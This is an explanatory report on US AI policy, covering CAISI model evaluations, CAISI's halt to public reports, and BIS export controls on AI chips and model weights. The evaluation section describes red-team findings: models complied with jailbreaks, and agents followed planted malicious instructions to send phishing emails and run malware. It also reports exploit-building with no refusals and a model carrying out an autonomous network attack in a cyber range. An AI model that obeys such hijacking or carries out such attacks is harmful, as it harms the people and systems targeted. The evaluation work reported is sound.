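In the AI Action Plan, the White House asked CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and CAISI released its first on September 30, 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The evaluators used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and ones CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

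The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini matched V3.1 at 35% lower cost on average, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. R1-0528, its most secure model, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, they sent phishing emails and ran malware. On its own, the 12-fold ratio is harder to interpret than the jailbreak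 percentages, because 12 times a very low rate may still be low.

CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models rather than DeepSeek's own service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out. That is the right test for a company that plans to host the model itself, but it is less informative about DeepSeek's app, which may have filters that the downloaded weights lack.

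CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This result depends on which questions the testers picked and which answers they judged misleading, and the testers work for a government that competes with China. In a later, more precise evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, NIST reported heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American company using the model in English might therefore hardly notice the censorship.

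The DeepSeek results are good evidence that the three models tested were weaker and easier to misuse than their American rivals. Lutnick said they proved that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but they are no evidence about foreign AI in general. Within a year CAISI tested a Chinese model that resisted hijacking much better than these three had.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI finished its evaluation of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. The table compares some of GLM-5.2's scores, in percent, with those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

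| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: security puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported bugs | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
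| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 is statistically level with Opus 4.8 on the science questions, where the standard errors are about two points. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, it trails by 19 points. That is about three times the combined standard error, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Z.ai had claimed its model was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than even the older Opus 4.6. Buyers should probably give private tests more weight than the scores developers choose to advertise.

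None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. An automated system that searches for new attacks had more success. GLM-5.2 resisted it longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step. It apparently responds more to malicious wording than to the danger of the task. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI treats these results as a lower limit on how much the model could be misused, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

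CAISI's latest published evaluation appears to be of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on July 16, 2026. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested only the model's cyber abilities. They released joint results a week after the model came out, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), and updated them in August.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this comparison, against 21.4% in CAISI's own report earlier that month. The difference is nearly three standard errors, so the two teams probably set up the test differently, and close comparisons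 of scores across the reports are unreliable.

The evaluators also tested Kimi K3 in a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

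Even one success is concerning, because Moonshot had promised to release the weights, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. But the range had no human defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the model would do worse against a company with a competent security team.

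### Money, staff and directors

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. This matches the institute's first budget in 2024 and is less than 1% of NIST's. There is no reliable public count of CAISI's staff. The Associated Press calls the unit "tiny" and reports that staff members have left.

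Outside partners fill some of the gaps. Besides Scale, NIST lists a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. But CAISI has also taken on more work. It has agreed with the General Services Administration to help test models in real federal workflows, and the two agencies plan to write checklists for the rest of the government, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

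CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director and was fired four days later. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and Khanna wrote that many people blamed the firing on hostility toward the company. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026), which cites a Commerce spokesperson's statement to Reuters. Khanna cited reports that the White House had pushed Fall out too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and in November CAISI still had no permanent director.

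The White House has meanwhile moved closer to running CAISI itself. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

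Supporters of the move hope it will bring CAISI more attention and money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to please the tech industry. Both could happen. Officials close to the president can act on a warning faster, but they have more reason to worry about how it will look.

### The halt to public reports

In May 2026 NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. By then CAISI and its predecessor had published only about five reports on named models. The reports published since the renaming have evaluated Chinese models and compared them with American ones. They describe, for example, how well GLM-5.2 resists misuse, but not what CAISI told American developers before they launched their models.

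On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing even these reports. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, the pause was to last while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which sets up classified testing of models' cyber abilities under other agencies. Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause directly and told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

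The reported reason was fear that people would use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed public report could help attackers by showing which model is best at a given kind of attack and where its safeguards are weakest, before the developer has fixed them. Publishing the test questions would also spoil them, since developers could train on them. And if a test draws on classified knowledge, even the score may reveal something about what the government knows.

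In a June 26 letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek report had helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the National Security Agency had an important role and wanted it to work with CAISI. The House Science Committee had just approved a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

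Secret evaluations also require outsiders to trust CAISI. If it publishes nothing, they cannot spot a badly designed test or tell whether officials ignored a warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence, and the same objection applies to secret evaluations.

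Secrecy is easiest to justify for test questions, unfixed flaws and anything that depends on classified knowledge. It is much harder to justify for overall scores on open-weight models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run ExploitBench on it, so withholding the scores would mostly keep them from defenders and buyers who lack the time or skill to run the tests themselves. For closed American models, CAISI could publish only a summary after release, much as its predecessor did with o1.

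CAISI has partly resumed publication. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 17, five weeks after the Journal's story, and the Kimi K3 results followed within a week. Neither covers censorship or propaganda, which the AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to examine, and in August Khanna asked whether CAISI would test for them again. CAISI has also continued to issue guidance, including NIST's October practices for agents that break the rules and the November draft on uplift, so the Associated Press went too far when it reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. But CAISI seems to have published no new evaluation of a named model between the August update on Kimi K3 and late November, and it has not published a pre-deployment evaluation of an American model since December 2024.

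## Export controls on AI chips

Unlike CAISI, BIS can act without a company's consent. It can refuse a license to export a chip, and anyone who willfully exports the chip anyway faces up to 20 years in prison. Since 2022 BIS has used this power mainly to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, although in 2025 and 2026 it also approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to them.

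### How a control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes Commerce to keep a list of sensitive items and require licenses to export them. BIS sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act exempts these rules from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, take comments and delay the start date, so a control can take effect on the day BIS publishes it.

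The regulations also apply outside the United States. A company may need a license to ship a controlled item from one foreign country to another, or to hand it to someone else within the same country. BIS also controls many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. This matters for AI because Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. In the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer can count as an export to the engineer's country, known as a deemed export.

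An exporter first classifies the item. Advanced chips fall under the code 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The exporter then checks whether the destination, the user or the use triggers a license requirement. Sending an advanced AI chip to China requires a license because of the destination. Sending far less sensitive goods to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, requires one because BIS has put Huawei on its Entity List of restricted buyers. A sale to an unlisted buyer can still require a license because of how the item will be used, for example in a Chinese supercomputer.

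BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a license for specified exports. A letter is faster to issue than a general rule, but it does not bind competitors that have not received one.

BIS has nine days to pass a license application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, a Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to a more senior committee, which votes, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. An applicant's chances also depend on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade officials to make an exception, while under case-by-case review officials weigh each application without a default answer.

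### Why chips are the point of control

Developers need algorithms, data and computing power to build a frontier model. Algorithms and data can cross a border in seconds, but chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, and a large training run needs thousands of them. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies make almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The United States can influence all these suppliers through its own technology or its alliances.

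Chips are still an imperfect target for export controls. They are small enough to carry in a suitcase, and people can use the same chip to run a shopping site or design a weapon. A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country without importing any.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure in the rules is total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The regulations write this as

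TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, and manufacturers' datasheets already count them that way. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the length stops a company from changing the result by quoting a different format.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The rules do not count this shortcut, so the figure used is 1,979 trillion, and the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The table lists the TPP of other chips, calculated the same way from their makers' published specifications.

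| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 8,000 |

The strictest control applies to data center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A lower tier covers other data center chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

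The H100 and H200 are more than three times over the main limit. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2,368 / 814, or 2.9, and it falls just short of both tests for the lower tier. Nvidia designed it for China with these limits in mind. But TPP does not count memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, and the H20 has higher memory bandwidth than the H100. Fast memory is especially useful for running a finished model, so the H20 was a better chip than one would expect from its TPP.

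### From the first rule to the diffusion rule

BIS began in August 2022 with "is informed" letters to Nvidia and AMD and issued a general rule on October 7. The rule covered chips that passed 4,800 on an almost identical measure, but only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed that connection to 400 gigabytes per second, kept the processors as fast as before, and sold the altered chips in China as the A800 and H800.

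In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and added performance density, which made it harder to get around the limit by combining many small chips. The new rule kept the license requirement for all of China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) explains. It also extended the requirement to about 40 countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Nvidia responded with the H20 chip.

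BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025 it told chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The immediate reason was that Huawei, despite being on the Entity List, had obtained processors from TSMC through another company.

The Biden administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. It exempted 18 allies from most limits, capped sales to most other countries and kept the near-ban for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also covered some model weights. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On May 13, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration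 announced it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months.

This caused confusion about the older rules. On May 31, 2026, BIS had to remind exporters that they still needed licenses to supply Chinese-owned companies in other countries, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, says Commerce acknowledged that month that suspending the diffusion rule had let Chinese firms buy advanced components without a license for over a year.

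### Selling the H200 to China

Trump first tightened the controls on China, then loosened them. In April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring a license for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the administration agreed to grant licenses, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance, in return for 25% of the revenue.

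The fee raised legal problems because the Act forbids charging for license applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration worked around this by imposing a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. Chips bound for China incur the tariff because they pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026, through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is less than half a percent below the performance limit, while Nvidia's newer B200 far exceeds both limits.

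An applicant must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. BIS says it will check the certifications, but the certifications depend heavily on what exporters and Chinese buyers choose to tell BIS.

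Opposition came from both parties. Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales* (2026). A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict chip exports, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports.

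Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later used a power in the 2018 Act to publish license records that are normally confidential. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals, made from December 2025 through May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

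These four companies account for 31% of the total, and all are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But that slightly overstates the case against BIS. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026) points out that only Tencent was on the list when BIS approved the licenses, apart from a brief listing of the others in February that the Pentagon withdrew. Tencent's share was 17%. BIS also turned down or held back most of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted.

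Other reports raise more basic doubts about the reviews. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that The New York Times visited the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, and found an empty building. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Chinese companies also commented on the conditions for their own purchases. Nvidia's top lawyer told lawmakers that Kessler had given him the draft conditions and that he had then relayed the companies' views to the government, according to a committee summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Consulting buyers is not improper in itself, but these buyers had an obvious interest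 in weaker screening.

Few chips reached China at first. In February a Commerce official said Nvidia had sold no H200s there (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July Kessler still described the number shipped as very small (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). China caused part of the delay. It let in the first deliveries in August under its own import licenses, and most of the chips the US allowed each company had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

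Sales then grew quickly. Business Today reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200s sold to China in the three months to October 2026. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those with American approval, though the policy still permits sales.

### Renting chips abroad

For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips partly because data centers there sold computing time to China.

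On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring licenses for these arrangements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, covers chips for any data center that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of more than 12 million. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to 758 of these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750.

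This limit is fairly low, but it still allows substantial AI training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Chips with a combined TPP 758 times that of one H800 could do the same training in about five months. A customer could also rent from separate data centers, since BIS adds their capacity together only if they work as a linked system.

The data center's existing customers count too, and operators already over the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. If an operator will not disclose enough about its customers, the rules presume that the exporter knows about the prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

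The same rule formally ended the diffusion rule and required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can still ship to their own operations there if they file reports. According to Holland & Knight, exports to the United Arab Emirates now require licenses as well, except for preapproved companies.

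BIS may have difficulty defending the rule in court. It had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it thought it lacked that authority. BIS can reply that the new rule regulates the chips and the data centers that hold them. That argument is plausible for a new shipment, but weaker for a foreign company that lawfully bought its chips years ago and is only changing its customers.

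BIS now also claims that the 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, including data centers that mainly served a Chinese company, and it has told violators to report themselves. This claim is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), emphasizes that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed its release, an unusual attempt by an agency to distance itself from its own regulation.

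### Smuggling and the capacity of BIS

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there is little evidence. The estimate rests largely on press reports, online listings and guesses about how many sales go unnoticed. The middle estimate is less than a sixth of the number of chips BIS approved for China in half a year.

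Prosecutors have proved some smuggling cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Those involved used false paperwork and relabeled some of the chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Tom's Hardware) reports that B300s, which are newer than anything Nvidia may sell to China, turned up in a data center used by China Telecom.

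American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, diverted some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to the committee summary in The Straits Times, Kessler allowed Nvidia's lawyer to speak to the Commerce investigators, who told him that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual". EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records on how officials handled the case.

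BIS has imposed large fines in related cases. In 2023 the disk maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. In 2025 the design software company Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million to BIS and the Justice Department over sales to a Chinese military university. Such fines are probably a stronger deterrent for companies with American assets than for shell companies, which can close quickly.

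BIS is small for this work, with fewer than 600 employees, who also handle exports of many thousands of other products. In 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised BIS's budget from $191 million to $235 million for fiscal year 2026, less than the $303 million requested. Under the remote access rule, BIS now also has to judge who is using chips inside foreign data centers, as well as who bought them.

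Technology could do some of the checking that export controls require. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that foreign companies renting out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). The software verifies the identity and location of each chip and already monitors more than 100,000 processors. It would help reveal a missing chip, but it cannot show what a remote customer is doing with a chip that has not been moved.

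### Whether the controls work

Supporters say the controls help American developers stay ahead and give governments time to prepare for dangerous uses of AI. The best evidence for this is China's difficulty in making its own chips. The House Select Committee on China (2025) argues that Huawei's leading AI chip at the time, the 910C, depended on processors obtained illegally from Taiwan, and that its planned successor, the 910D, was less capable because Chinese factories could not make processors as good. The committee also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the government was rationing production at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. It attributes these shortages to controls on chipmaking machines and fast memory. The committee wants tighter controls, but its account fits Kessler's 2025 estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

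Chinese developers have complained of the same problem. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's difficulty was the ban on advanced chips, not money. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the leading American models. That gap is consistent with a shortage of chips, but the estimate cannot show how far behind the model would have been without controls.

China nevertheless has a lot of computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects it to reach the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026 and to add 1.3 million in 2027, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German finance site. About 23% of the supply is abroad. The institute expected remote access to provide half of the growth in 2027. Fist, who now works there, thinks the November rule could roughly halve the growth from remote access,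 which would mean China gains about 325,000 fewer H100 equivalents that year, a quarter of the total expected growth. By comparison, all 879,000 approved chips would equal more than half of the capacity expected for China at the end of 2026.

Nvidia and its allies argue that the controls instead speed up China's own industry. A Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia will buy from Huawei, whose revenue will pay for better chips. The company's engineers will also write software for Huawei's hardware, which makes it harder to switch back to Nvidia later. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* also reports that Huawei now expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. James describes Chinese chips as taking over China's domestic market.

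These facts show that China is replacing American chips with its own, but American controls are only part of the reason. In 2015, years before the controls on AI chips, China set goals for making its own chips. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing itself limited imports, which suggests that it values an independent chip industry more than access to Nvidia's chips. FDD disagrees with Nvidia and argues that H200 sales help China manage the shortage until its own chips are ready.

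A chip shortage caused by export controls can slow Chinese AI developers now and strengthen Chinese chipmakers later. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how fast China's factories can expand without the best foreign chipmaking machines. For now, the evidence favors the argument that controls delay Chinese developers, because Huawei has plenty of willing customers and too few chips to sell them. That would change if China learned to make advanced chips in large numbers, so the controls on chipmaking machines and memory are at least as important as those on finished chips.

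### The American AI Exports Program

Commerce also promotes exports of American AI technology. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which gave the department 90 days to create an American AI Exports Program. The aim is for other countries to build their AI industries on American technology before Chinese companies can supply them.

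Groups of companies propose packages that must include chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming. They also name the target countries, explain who will build and run the data centers, and list the federal help they want. The Secretary of Commerce chooses the winners in consultation with State, Defense, Energy and the White House science office.

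Winning packages get priority for existing federal support, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. The State Department chairs the group that coordinates this support. The order provides no new money and sets no sales target, so the program's success will be hard to judge. American companies also already dominate the market for advanced chips and might have won a given contract without the program.

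Every package still has to comply with the export controls, so Commerce is promoting some of the same sales that BIS has to police. The conflict is sharpest in countries friendly with both the United States and China, where a buyer may be a valuable customer for American companies but may also give China access to the chips. In late 2025, BIS approved exports of tens of thousands of advanced chips, worth about $1 billion, to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In a letter, Rep. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to both countries' close ties with China.

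The exemption for American companies in the November 2026 rule eases this conflict in the five countries where BIS fears diversion. An American cloud company can expand its data centers in Malaysia without a license if it files reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. This makes the chips easier to supervise and favors American business, but governments that want to own their data centers may not welcome it.

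## Export controls and reporting rules for AI models

Customs officers can, at least in principle, inspect chips because they are physical goods. An AI model is a file, and most customers never receive a copy. They type a prompt, and the developer's computers send back an answer. The US government faced a similar difficulty in the 1990s, when it tried to stop encryption software from leaving the country.

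### Encryption software in the 1990s

During the Cold War the State Department controlled exports of encryption along with weapons, because soldiers and spies were its main users. By the early 1990s ordinary companies needed encryption for email and banking, but State still treated strong encryption software as a munition. It gave quick approval to mass-market programs only if their keys were at most 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days, mostly using idle time on about 120 computers.

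Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the human-readable text of the program, but the State Department told him he needed a license. In 1995 he sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, arguing that the government was making him ask permission to speak. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. She then held that the department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that forbids speech without official approval.

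In November 1996, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to Commerce. Commerce still required a license to export strong encryption and treated posting its source code on the internet as an export, but it exempted the same code printed in a book. In 1997, volunteers in Europe used this exemption to legally rebuild PGP, a popular American encryption program, by scanning printed copies of its source code.

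Patel also struck down Commerce's rules, and in May 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court agreed with her in *Bernstein v. United States*. The majority objected that officials could refuse a license on vague national security grounds, with no firm deadline and no court review. The opinion never became binding precedent because the court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

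Commerce relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Anyone could now post publicly available source code after notifying the government, and companies could sell most retail encryption products abroad after a single technical review. In April 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech. Bernstein continued his case until 2003, when a judge dismissed it after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against him.

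The change came partly because of the lawsuits, but also because American software companies were losing sales and the controls could not keep good encryption from foreigners who could write it themselves. For example, two Belgians designed the cipher that NIST chose as the national standard in 2000.

### The 2025 control on model weights

BIS first added AI models to its list of controlled items in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The control applied to the weights of closed models, which the public cannot download, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had used the same threshold for reporting. Reaching it would take roughly three months with 30,000 H100 chips running at about 40% of their full speed on 16-bit numbers.

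The Biden administration wanted to keep such models from people who might use them for chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass surveillance or human rights abuses, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Sending their weights abroad would generally have required a license, with exemptions for companies based in closely allied countries. A companion rule covered some weights that developers trained abroad with American technology.

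BIS exempted open-weight models because the regulations do not apply to information that is already public. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since restricting a model does little when anyone can download a better one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

The number of operations used to train a model is a crude measure of how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, so a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. A license requirement for developers also does not prevent theft, so the control would have been most useful for making companies secure the model weights they stored abroad.

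The control on model weights never took practical effect because the Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025. BIS deleted the entry for model weights when it formally ended the rule in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. General restrictions still apply to weights, such as those on exports to embargoed countries, but BIS no longer has a control specific to them. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Commerce used its export powers to shut down two models whose weights had not been transferred.

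### The order to Anthropic

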